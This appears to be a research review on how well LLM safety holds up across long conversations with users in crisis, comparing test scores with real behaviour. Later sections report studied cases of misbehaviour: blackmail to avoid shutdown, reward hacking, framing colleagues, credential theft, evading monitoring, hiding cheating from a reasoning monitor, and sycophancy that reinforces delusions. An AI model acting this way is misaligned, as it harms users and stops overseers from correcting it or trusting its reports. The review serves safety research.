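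The study is small, with one reply for nearly every combination of model, message and length. The raters could also tell how much history preceded each reply. The comparison is somewhat artificial because the models were given the same history. The study shows that Claude and GPT-5.2 could recover from another model's mistakes, but not whether they would have let a conversation reach that point themselves.

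### Risk that builds from turn to turn

In SIM-VAIL, a testing framework, each chatbot's replies affect how its conversation develops. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play users with one of five conditions, including depression, mania and psychosis, and one of six aims, such as winning approval for a risky plan. They paired the resulting 30 user profiles with nine chatbots and ran each pairing three times, for a total of 810 conversations. Each conversation had at most ten turns, each consisting of a message and its reply. Another model rated every turn from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

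The average rating rose as the conversations went on, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis and more gradually with depressed users. Individual conversations followed four patterns: the risk stayed low, climbed slowly, jumped early and stayed high, or rose and then fell. Newer models were generally safer, except for the Grok models.

Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute the rise to a loop in which supportive replies strengthen the user's problem. For example, a depressed user says everything is hopeless, and the chatbot replies that it is understandable to withdraw from people. The user feels understood, withdraws further and returns more hopeless, and the chatbot validates that too. A rater who saw only one of these replies might approve of it.

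The loop may not have caused the rise in average risk. The simulated users were told to probe for weaknesses, so their later messages may have been harder to answer well. The method could also understate the rise. Simulated users could end a conversation early once they had drawn out a failure, so the conversations that went wrong fastest may have contributed fewer late turns.

The version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 includes stronger evidence that early mistakes contribute to later ones. The University of Oxford, one of the institutions behind the study, reports that replacing a single concerning reply early in a conversation made later exchanges safer. The benefit lasted for five further turns, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. An early mistake can lead to later ones either because the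 chatbot builds on it or because the user responds to it, and a longer conversation gives it more time to do so.

A conversation can also improve on one measure while getting worse on another. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, 43 clinicians and trainees played fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open-weight model. Each conversation had seven messages, each disclosing one more risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness or a previous attempt. The participants put prepared statements into their own words and assessed 829 replies.

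The model became more likely to acknowledge the risk as the conversation went on. The odds rose by about 62% every two turns, so they roughly quadrupled between the first turn and the seventh. Over the same turns, the model became less likely to invite the client to keep talking. When the client disclosed past self-harm, the chance of an invitation fell from about 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh.

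That drop is small in percentage points because only 14% of all the model's replies invited the client to continue, but the chance of an invitation fell by more than four-fifths. The model nearly always expressed empathy and told the client to contact someone, but only 41% of replies named a specific service. A client who had disclosed seven risk factors would typically receive sympathy and advice to seek help elsewhere, with no encouragement to say more. A test that scored only the recognition of risk would have shown the model improving.

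The clinicians tested only one model, from early 2025. Each extra turn also added a risk factor, so the model may have been reacting to how serious the client's situation had become rather than to the length of the conversation.

### Whether length itself does harm

The effects of a conversation's length and content are hard to separate because people usually reveal more as they talk. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) describes the evidence on length as scant even for ordinary factual questions.

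Nicholls and colleagues think the harm they saw required a delusional story long enough to draw the model in. They doubt that an equally long but ordinary conversation would have had the same effect. Cheng (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, likewise found that how the user applied pressure mattered. Three models went an average of 9.21 turns before crossing a safety boundary when the user's messages followed a fixed progression, but only 4.64 when the user adapted to their replies.

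Two other studies report null results, but neither tested conversations longer than 18 turns. Aquilina and colleagues varied how quickly the user's distress grew and found no effect on average. All of their conversations had 16 turns, so they tested pace and not length. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) presents a safety system for mental-health chatbots. The system's ability to detect risk did not differ significantly between conversations of up to 10 turns and those of 11 to 18. That is encouraging for a purpose-built system, but the lack of a significant difference over so few turns can't rule out a decline over hundreds.

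Kalinich and colleagues come closest to an answer, because they inserted the same statements at different depths. Detection fell even in therapy transcripts that nobody had written to mislead a model. But therapy often touches on despair, which could itself make a suicidal statement stand out less. An experiment could better separate the effects of length and distress by putting the same crisis message after a long chat about cooking, after a long conversation about distress, and after no conversation at all.

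The evidence so far suggests that longer conversations do damage mainly by letting harmful content accumulate. A developer who tests a model by adding a hundred turns of small talk before a crisis message could therefore miss the most important failures.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

Most of these experiments would be impossible with real people in crisis. A researcher can't ask a suicidal person to have the same conversation with nine chatbots, or give someone a delusion to see whether the replies change. Simulated users make both possible without putting anyone at risk. These simulations can show that a model is capable of a particular failure, and which of several models handles the same situation best.

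These experiments can't show how often the failure occurs. The University of Oxford warns against reading the SIM-VAIL results as estimates for ordinary use, because the framework deliberately puts chatbots under pressure.

Simulated users also behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks for AI assistants. The simulators were too cooperative, too alike in style and rarely frustrated, so the assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were more polite than people and asked more questions. They were particularly poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

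Neither of those studies concerned mental health, but a cooperative simulated user could easily make a chatbot look better than it is in a crisis test by accepting the first suggestion to call a helpline. A real person might ignore the suggestion, take offence or change the subject. SIM-VAIL's simulated users, which were looking for weaknesses, could make a chatbot look worse than it would be with most people. The direction of the bias depends on the instructions researchers give the simulator.

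Some simulated conversations are unrealistic. In one from *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, apparently while still chatting. ChatGPT responded positively to each development. A researcher who scored only whether the user had accepted help would have counted this conversation as a success.

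Checks by clinicians can catch some of these problems. In Aquilina and colleagues' study, two clinically trained raters read a sample of the messages. Their judgements matched the intended level of distress well (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) and the intended presence of a delusion moderately well (0.57). The messages therefore expressed roughly what the researchers wanted, but people in such a state might not write them. *DelusionEval* (2026) avoids that problem by using real conversations and varying how much of each one a model receives.

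A simulated user also has no life outside the chat. *It is the journey not the destination*, an opinion article, argues that people can deteriorate over days or weeks through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from others, even when no single reply is unsafe. An experiment that scores only the chatbot's replies would miss that harm, however many turns the conversation had.

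## Comparisons of successive models, closed and open

A developer can give a new model the same tests as its predecessor to see whether single answers or whole conversations improved more. Anthropic published such figures in December 2025 for messages about suicide and self-harm. Between two generations of Claude, conversations improved more than answers to single messages, which is the reverse of the pattern in gatekeepers.

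### From Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5

Anthropic ran three tests on both models. The single-turn test used synthetic messages. The multi-turn test used longer conversations and checked, among other things, whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. In the replay test, each model continued real conversations in which older Claude models had sometimes responded badly. Changing course is harder in this test because a model reads the old replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them.

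| Test | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Percentage points | Fall in failures | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages, clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% | 1.4 | 50% | 0.71 |
| Multi-turn conversations | 56% | 86% | 30 | 68% | 1.57 |
| Replayed conversations | 36% | 91% | 55 | 86% | 2.89 |

For the multi-turn test, the change in log-odds is ln(86/14) − ln(56/44) = 1.815 − 0.241 = 1.574.

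On all three measures, the improvement was smallest for single messages and largest for replayed conversations. Dividing the changes in log-odds by 1.8 gives effect sizes of about 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6. Six months after their course, the Austrian gatekeepers had gained 0.60 on knowledge and no more than 0.24 on any measure of behaviour.

Opus 4.5 still did worse in conversations than on single messages. It failed in 14% of multi-turn scenarios and 9% of replays, against 1.4% of single messages. But the gap in level between single messages and multi-turn scenarios shrank from 41.2 points to 12.6, because the gain was 1.4 points on single messages and 30 points in multi-turn scenarios. The gap in gain is therefore 1.4 − 30 = −28.6 points.

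The multi-turn result is less certain than it appears in the table because the test is small. The scores and margins of error that Anthropic later published fit a set of about 50 scenarios, so Opus 4.1 probably handled 28 of them well and Opus 4.5 handled 43. A difference of 15 is very unlikely to be due to chance. But with so few scenarios, the true fall in failures could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 85%, which includes the 50% fall for single messages. The larger gain in multi-turn conversations is therefore well established in percentage points but not on the other two measures.

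### Revised figures and newer models

Two of Opus 4.5's scores have since changed. One is its replay score, which Anthropic first reported as 70% and later corrected to 91%. In the system card (the report a developer publishes alongside a model) for the next model, Opus 4.6, Anthropic explains that the 70% came from an earlier version of Opus 4.5. Even at 70%, replayed conversations would have improved more than single messages on every measure, though only slightly more on the fall in failures (53% against 50%).

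The change to the single-turn score matters more. The system card puts Opus 4.5 at 99.56%, not 98.6%. The scores for two smaller models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, also differ from the earlier ones, so the company probably changed the test. The new table leaves out Opus 4.1, so a comparison would have to use its old score of 97.2%. That would mix two tests, but it shows how sensitive the comparison is to small changes when scores are near 100%. Failures would fall by 84% and log-odds would rise by 1.87, both larger changes than in multi-turn conversations. Less than one extra success per hundred messages would therefore reverse the result on two of the three measures.

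The rapid gains did not continue in the next model. Opus 4.6 scored 82% (± 11) in multi-turn conversations, compared with 86% (± 10) for Opus 4.5. It scored highest on the replay test, but its lead was within the margin of error.

Some of the gap between the single-message and conversation scores comes from how each test defines success. The system card reports the share of harmless replies for single messages, but in conversations Claude must also be helpful to succeed. In Anthropic's child-safety tests, Opus 4.5 scored 99.91% on single messages and 99% in conversations, so having several exchanges does not by itself lower the score much.

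Automated scores can also miss a decline. Sonnet 4.6's results improved on those of recent models, but Anthropic's own reviewers found crisis conversations in which it referred users to help late or not at all. It also presented itself as an alternative to helplines and affirmed users' fears about seeking help from crisis services. The automated grading did not cover these faults. Anthropic changed Claude.ai's standing instructions, which appeared to reduce the faults to about the level of Sonnet 4.5. Developers who build on the model do not get those instructions unless they add them.

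The company then updated its automated graders to check for crisis referrals and for how the model presents its own role. This stricter grading lowered Opus 4.6's score in multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm from 82% at its release to 64%, though the model had not changed. The newer Claude Mythos Preview scored 94% under the new grading.

Progress since then has been uneven. Anthropic reported some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with them by changing Claude.ai's instructions. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests in general about as well in conversations as Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single messages somewhat more often than other recent models, but Anthropic found it about as good as Mythos 5 in conversations. If training mainly taught models to pass short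 tests, we would expect Mythos 5.1 to have done worse in conversations rather than on single messages.

### A weaker result on sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Anthropic measures it by having one Claude model act out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges with the model under test, and another model grade the transcript. Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions in these audits. On Petri, a public version of the audit, the Claude 4.5 models did better on sycophancy than all the other leading models tested.

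The results were very different when the company gave the models real conversations in which an older Claude model might have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%.

Anthropic attributes these scores to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. The company trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which could feel excessive to users, and then reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5. This explanation fits the order of the three models, but they also differ in other ways, so the scores alone cannot confirm it.

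The trade-off also does not explain why Opus 4.5 corrected course in 91% of replays about mental health and suicide. A user in danger may give the model a clearer reason to change direction than a user who is enjoying agreement. This is consistent with the experiment by Nicholls and colleagues, in which Opus 4.5 became more protective after a long sycophantic history with a user who had an obvious delusion.

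Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of the replayed conversations, but some of the other 90% may have needed no correction, because Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations and did not select those with inappropriate replies. If only a quarter of the set needed correction, 10% of the whole set would be 40% of the conversations that needed it. Anthropic still concludes that all its models have significant room for improvement. The result suggests that scores differ between simulated audits and replays, but it cannot show whether Opus 4.5 was better or worse at correcting course than its predecessor, Opus 4.1, because Anthropic gave no replay score for the older model.

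### Transluce's comparison of 77 model variants

Developers write and mark these tests themselves, so an outside comparison is valuable. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit research organisation, published a study of more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants. The study covered models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others released between May 2024 and July 2026.

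The researchers created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult cases. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how real people talk to their chatbots, which made the simulations more realistic. Automated judges checked for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest, such as helping with fiction about suicide, are more exploratory.

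Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they helped users reach human support more often than older models did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Anthropic reported its sycophancy audit scores only relative to one another, so they do not show how often a model failed. It had once considered Opus 4.1 to have very low rates of sycophancy, yet Opus 4, released a few months earlier, reinforced delusions or mania in more than two-thirds of Transluce's conversations. If a model failed in 75% of conversations, reducing that rate by 70% to 85% would still leave failures in 11% to 23% of them.

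Many of the remaining problems arise when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models will still help with creative writing about suicide when the details suggest the user is writing about themselves. In a few cases they helped write farewell notes. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, said in Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) that models are not good at detecting the distress behind such requests.

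Axios also reports that helpful and harmful content increasingly appear in the same reply. A model may urge the user to seek support and then supply the farewell note anyway. This is an improvement on older models, which more often supplied such material without expressing concern, but the user still receives it.

Scoring each behaviour separately can hide replies that offer support but also contain harmful material. Suppose 90% of a model's replies offer support and 20% contain harmful material. The two shares add up to 110%, so at least 10% of replies must do both. A researcher who counted only offers of support would give those replies full marks. OpenAI's reward formula for GPT-5, which multiplies helpfulness by safety, would give them zero, but only if the grader recognised the material as harmful. To recognise a farewell note as harmful, the grader would have to notice that the user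 intends suicide.

Transluce tested only conversations, so its study cannot show whether models improved more on short tests. It does show that they improved in conversation on a test their developers had not written. However, the older models were available only through the interface for software developers, and may have behaved differently in the apps that most people used. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* provides some reassurance, because it tested two generations in the ordinary chat interface and also found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less.

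### Closed and open-weight models

In tests that include both kinds of model, closed ones often score higher, sometimes by a wide margin. In Spiral-Bench, a test by the AI researcher Sam Paech, the open-weight model Kimi-K2 plays a trusting, easily influenced user in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. The Decoder reports that two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3, scored over 86 points for safety, while the open-weight DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. o3 came out before that version of DeepSeek-R1, so age alone does not explain the difference. On DistressBench, Rein and colleagues found that the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick came last, with 41.2% against a median of 71.4%.

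In other results, open and closed models overlap more. In the study by Aquilina and colleagues, the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B followed the same pattern with delusional users as the closed GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Two closed models, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, did badly in the experiment by Nicholls and colleagues. Using its own tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 had stronger safety properties than both the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and the closed GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast.

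These differences therefore cannot be attributed to open weights themselves. The weaker open-weight models may be smaller, or their developers may have spent less on safety training. A test score also covers only the version the developer released, and later fine-tuning by someone else can weaken an open-weight model's safety. None of these comparisons gives both short-test and conversation scores for an open-weight model before and after safety training, so they cannot show whether the gap between short-test and conversation gains differs between closed and open models.

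### What else changed between generations

Even two generations of the same closed model can differ in much more than safety fine-tuning. A new model may be larger, have different initial training data, and be better at following any long conversation. If the effects of safety training and of everything else simply add up, then

gap in gain = (safety training's effect on test answers − its effect on conversations) + (other changes' effect on test answers − their effect on conversations).

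Anthropic's figures for single messages and multi-turn conversations give only the total, −28.6 points. In an extreme case, safety training could have produced the whole 1.4-point gain on single messages, and better general ability the whole 30-point gain in conversations. The total would be the same, even though safety training had improved only the test answers.

Such an extreme split is unlikely. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 90% in Anthropic's multi-turn test, about the same as Opus 4.5, so size alone cannot explain the improvement. The regressions in Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also show that responses to people in crisis do not automatically improve from one generation to the next. The two versions of Opus 4.5 that scored 70% and 91% on the replay test presumably shared most of their training, so some late change, not necessarily to safety training, may have made much of the difference.

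Anthropic attributes part of the multi-turn gain to newer models being better at acknowledging users' beliefs with empathy without reinforcing them. This explanation describes how the conversations improved, but not which part of training improved them.

Developers also use these tests to decide what to fix. A developer may spend months studying how one model failed a test before testing the next, so behaviour may improve more on that test than in conversations the developer has never examined. Transluce's results make it unlikely that this explains all of the improvement, but they cannot separate the effect of safety training from the effects of other changes. That requires an experiment that varies only the safety training.

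## Training experiments: what changes when the training changes

Researchers can train identical copies of a model differently and then give them all the same tests, so any difference in the results comes from the training or from chance. This is the closest counterpart to a randomised trial of gatekeeper training. In several of these experiments, safety training improved answers on tests that resembled the training examples much more than it improved behaviour elsewhere. In others, the improvement carried over well, sometimes from a small set of examples. None of the experiments tested conversations with people in crisis, so they show how safety training generalises but not how much it helps a suicidal user.

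### From chat to agent tasks

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment on models that learn reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the Anthropic researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its instructions or through training documents. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to programming.

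Safety training with ordinary chats then produced good behaviour in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agent tasks. A researcher who had tested only chats would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the first part of the experiment with four open-weight models and got inconsistent results. In one run, Olmo 3 7B gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the questions in one set and 5.5% in another, yet it framed a colleague in 65% of the trials that gave it the chance. In a second run of the same training, it did so in 39%. A comparison model that had no opportunity to cheat also became somewhat more likely to misbehave, so cheating may not explain all of the misbehaviour. Two larger models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family did not learn to cheat from documents alone. Golechha and colleagues did not add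 chat-based safety training afterwards, so their work doesn't test whether such training leaves agent behaviour unchanged.

Anthropic had already met a similar problem in its released models. In up to 96% of runs of a fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which then consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. To check this explanation, Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of the training on a smaller model, as described in its shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*. Misbehaviour in agent tests fell only slightly and soon stopped falling.

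Kutasov and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three agent tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The "near-copies" training examples put the model itself in a dilemma, as the tests do. In the "advice" examples, a user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it with them.

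| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens, or word pieces) | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with good actions and ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting of replies | – | 19% |
| Advice to users, with replies rewritten to fit Claude's constitution | 3 million | About 1% |

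In every near-copy example, the model declined to misbehave. Training on examples that showed only the right action still reduced misbehaviour only slightly, while training on examples that also explained the choice removed most of it.

Chat-based safety training can improve behaviour in agent tasks. Training on the advice examples did so using about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of near-copies. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal, since leaving out the final rewriting removed nearly all of the benefit.

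Training on near-copies reduced misbehaviour on the three tests but not in a broader set of automated audits, which covered situations unlike the training examples. This is also a gap in gain, although Kutasov and colleagues give no audit figures to calculate its size. The model trained on advice misbehaved the least of the experimental models on an older version of the audits.

Anthropic saw the same pattern in models it released. It trained Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the test scenarios, and that model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Still, both results are a reason to distrust improvements on a test that developers used to guide their changes, as Spring Health did when it revised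 its mental-health product in response to its VERA-MH score.

Another experiment is closer to the gatekeeper studies because it measured both knowledge and behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the texts did not describe the test. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, whereas knowledge did not predict helping among the gatekeepers in Quebec or the Netherlands. However, the models had received different amounts of training text, and more text could have improved recall and behaviour separately. Kutasov and colleagues also report that later reinforcement learning improved recall without improving answers to open-ended questions about the model's values.

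Making training chats look more like agent tasks can also help. The researchers took ordinary chats in which users made harmful requests, added descriptions of tools the model could use, and varied the standing instructions. Although the model never needed the tools, mixing in these chats led to a small but significant increase in how quickly it improved on the agent tests.

These experiments guided most of the changes to Claude's safety training data between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. That makes it more plausible that better safety training, and not just greater general ability, contributed to the large improvement in crisis conversations from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5. But the experiments measured blackmail and sabotage, mostly in models smaller than Opus, and Anthropic wrote both the training examples and the tests.

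### A model that misbehaved only for a score

Test results and behaviour can also diverge when behaviour gets worse but test results stay good. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a large Claude model on 80 tasks whose scoring they knew it could exploit. They took the tasks from Anthropic's real training to see what might have happened if the company had done less to prevent cheating.

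The resulting model attacked outside computer systems in simulated security tests, stole credentials and tried to evade monitoring, all to get a better score. Before this training, it had never made an unauthorised attack in the same simulations. Yet the trained model appeared well behaved in tests without a clear grader or a reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues conclude that its problems would have been very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests.

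*T* barely changed and *B* fell, so the gap in gain is positive even though nobody had tried to improve the test answers. The model behaved worse when it saw a grader, whereas the usual worry about test recognition is that a model behaves better because it can tell that someone is evaluating it.

The experiment used a single model that the researchers had deliberately trained on flawed tasks. The result may not carry over to crisis support, because a conversation with a suicidal person normally has no visible score to pursue. But the experiment does show that a model can behave well in ordinary tests and still misbehave severely in other circumstances. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not revealed how severe the misalignment was. It thinks updated training tasks have since reduced the biased reasoning it found in its models,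 but it could not identify a single root cause.

Qi and colleagues recommend looking for flaws in training tasks, monitoring the training, and adding methods such as inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploiting a flaw is acceptable there, in the hope that it will not learn to break rules elsewhere.

### From single messages to conversations

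Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, tested directly whether safety learned from single messages holds in conversation. They used two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model that reads images and text. Their tests combine images with messages and mostly concern harmful requests, so the results may differ for text-only models and for users who need support but ask for nothing harmful.

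Hu and colleagues compared their method, SaFeR-Steer, which trains on conversations of up to ten turns, with six existing methods that train on single messages. Another model scored each reply for safety from −3 to 3. A reply to a single message passed only if it scored 3, while a conversation passed if its replies averaged at least 2.8.

Two of the six single-message methods made the models less safe even on single messages. The table shows results for the other four methods and SaFeR-Steer on the larger, 7-billion-parameter model. The last three columns list the gain on single messages first, then the gain in conversations.

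| Training | Single messages passed | Conversations passed | Percentage points | Fall in failures | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.2% | 24.7% | – | – | – |
| TIS (single messages) | 82.5% | 36.7% | 26.3; 12.0 | 60%; 16% | 1.30; 0.57 |
| SPA-VL (single messages) | 77.1% | 37.3% | 20.9; 12.6 | 48%; 17% | 0.97; 0.60 |
| MMDPO (single messages) | 67.9% | 26.5% | 11.7; 1.8 | 27%; 2% | 0.50; 0.10 |
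| SaFeR-VLM (single messages) | 74.5% | 55.2% | 18.3; 30.5 | 42%; 41% | 0.82; 1.33 |
| SaFeR-Steer (conversations) | 87.9% | 64.9% | 31.7; 40.2 | 72%; 53% | 1.73; 1.73 |

TIS, SPA-VL and MMDPO all produced a gap in gain, whichever measure is used. Each raised both scores but raised the test score much more, which is the closest match in these experiments to the gatekeeper finding.

The model scored 31.6 points lower in conversations than on single messages before TIS training and 45.8 points lower afterwards, so the training widened the gap by 14.3 points. Hu and colleagues describe the low conversation scores as a collapse, which overstates the effect of the training.

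Conversations also offer more chances to fail. If a model gave a fully safe reply to 82.5% of messages, independently each time, only about 32% of six-turn conversations would be fully safe. A low conversation score therefore doesn't prove that the model became less careful as the conversation went on. But the same calculation can't explain the small gain, because it predicts a rise from about 3% to 32% with TIS training, much steeper than the actual rise from 24.7% to 36.7%.

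SaFeR-VLM is an exception. It also trains on single messages, but the larger model gained more in conversations than on single messages, in both percentage points and log-odds. On the smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, its gains were closer together, at 23.7 points on single messages and 19.8 in conversations. Training on single messages does not always produce a gap, so the gap must depend on more than the number of turns in the training examples.

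One of the largest gaps between single messages and conversations was in helpfulness, which safety scores alone would not have shown. TIS raised the share of single messages that the larger model answered helpfully from 60.3% to 74.2%, but in conversations the share fell from 46.5% to 33.2%. A developer who tested only single messages would have seen the model become safer and more helpful, and would have missed the drop in conversations.

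### What training on conversations adds

SaFeR-Steer first turns single requests into conversations, some innocent and some that gradually reveal a harmful purpose. It then trains a model on about 12,900 example conversations with safe and helpful replies. Finally, the model practises with a tutor, a second model that plays a difficult user, marks each reply and adapts its next message to the first model's weaknesses. This stage resembles rehearsal with feedback in a gatekeeper course.

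The reward in the final stage covers the whole conversation. If *r*ₜ is the mark for turn *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

*R* = *λ* × min(*r*ₜ) + (1 − *λ*) × mean(*r*ₜ),

where *λ* sets how much weight the worst reply gets. Suppose *λ* is 0.5 and a five-turn conversation has four replies marked 0.9 and one marked 0.1. The mean is 0.74, but the reward is only 0.42. Five replies marked 0.74 would have the same mean and a reward of 0.74. The formula thus discourages a model from making up for one dangerous reply with several good ones.

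To find out which parts of the training mattered, Hu and colleagues trained several versions of the smaller model, each with one change. Each score below is the share of conversations that passed on safety.

| Version of the smaller model | Conversations passed |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 12.6% |
| Example replies to single messages | 21.8% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning on single messages | 17.1% |
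| Example replies in conversations | 41.6% |
| The same, plus practice with the tutor | 55.5% |
| Practice with the tutor, without the example conversations first | 24.5% |

Training on conversation examples raised the score by 29 points, compared with 9 for single-message examples. Part of this difference may be because each conversation contains several replies to learn from. Reinforcement learning helped after conversation examples but lowered the score after single-message ones. Practice with the tutor also helped much less when the model had not first seen good examples. The details of practice mattered less. Replacing the worst-reply formula and using fixed messages instead of an adaptive tutor each lowered the score by about 4.5 points.

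This comparison separates the effects of the two kinds of training better than a comparison of released models can. Because it covers only conversation scores, it shows how to improve conversations but not how large the gap in gain would have been under each version.

The safety gains from training on conversations also carried over to single messages. SaFeR-Steer scored higher on single-message safety tests than any of the six methods trained on single messages. At least on these tests, developers therefore don't have to give up safety on single messages to improve it in conversations.

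The size of the conversation gain is less certain, because Hu and colleagues built the training and test conversations in much the same way. On SafeMT, a multi-turn benchmark from another group, the smaller model's safety score rose 24.8 points, from 42.3% to 67.0% (1.02 in log-odds), compared with 43.0 points (2.17 in log-odds) on their own tests. The two benchmarks differ in scoring and difficulty, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But much of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar conversations, which is better evidence than the larger gain on their own tests.

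### What a model writes and what it does

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

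During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features associated with cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose there were 100 cases of cheating at the start, 11 of them unmentioned. If cheating increased by 26%, as its typical features did, there would be 126 cases at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned cheating would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned cheating would have fallen only from 89 cases to 80. The 61% figure exaggerates the decline in open cheating because it is based on word counts, and a model can use fewer of those words while still admitting to a case.

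The wording of the model's reasoning improved while its behaviour got worse, which is the most extreme form of a gap in gain. A developer who monitored only that wording would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

For comparison, Google did a similar run with the reasoning hidden from the grader. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions. It may not have caused the increase in cheating, because models often learn to exploit flawed tasks during reinforcement learning and might have done so here without any pressure on their reasoning.

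Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the incident to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy removes only one cause of hidden cheating. Golechha and colleagues found that Olmo models sometimes reasoned as though they were solving a programming problem honestly and then cheated, although no penalty targeted their reasoning. This happened more often when training strongly penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour.

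The same risk could affect training for crisis conversations. Rewarding a model for writing that a user may be suicidal might make it write this more often without making it offer more help.

### Harmless retraining of open-weight models

A model's safety can also change after release, when someone retrains an open-weight model for a new purpose, such as answering customers' questions. Even harmless training examples may weaken its safeguards.

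Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, retrained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on two sets of general questions and answers. Each set had about 14,600 examples and no safety-related questions. Before and after retraining, they gave the models the 440 unsafe instructions in SORRY-Bench and counted how often each model complied. Compliance rose substantially in every case.

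To find the cause, the researchers kept the questions the same but had the Llama model write the answers before retraining it on them. Compliance then rose much less, and it fell after one pass through one of the training sets. The unfamiliar content or style of the human-written answers therefore caused most of the earlier rise, rather than retraining itself.

The scores also varied by chance. Fraser and colleagues repeated each retraining five times with different random seeds, which determine details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the compliance rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. A researcher who trained only one model could mistake such a difference for the effect of a safety method.

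An overall score can also hide changes in the few cases that matter most for suicide prevention. Self-harm is one of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories, each of which has ten instructions. If a model went from refusing all ten self-harm instructions to following them all, its total score would change by only 2.3 points, about a quarter of the difference between those two seeds.

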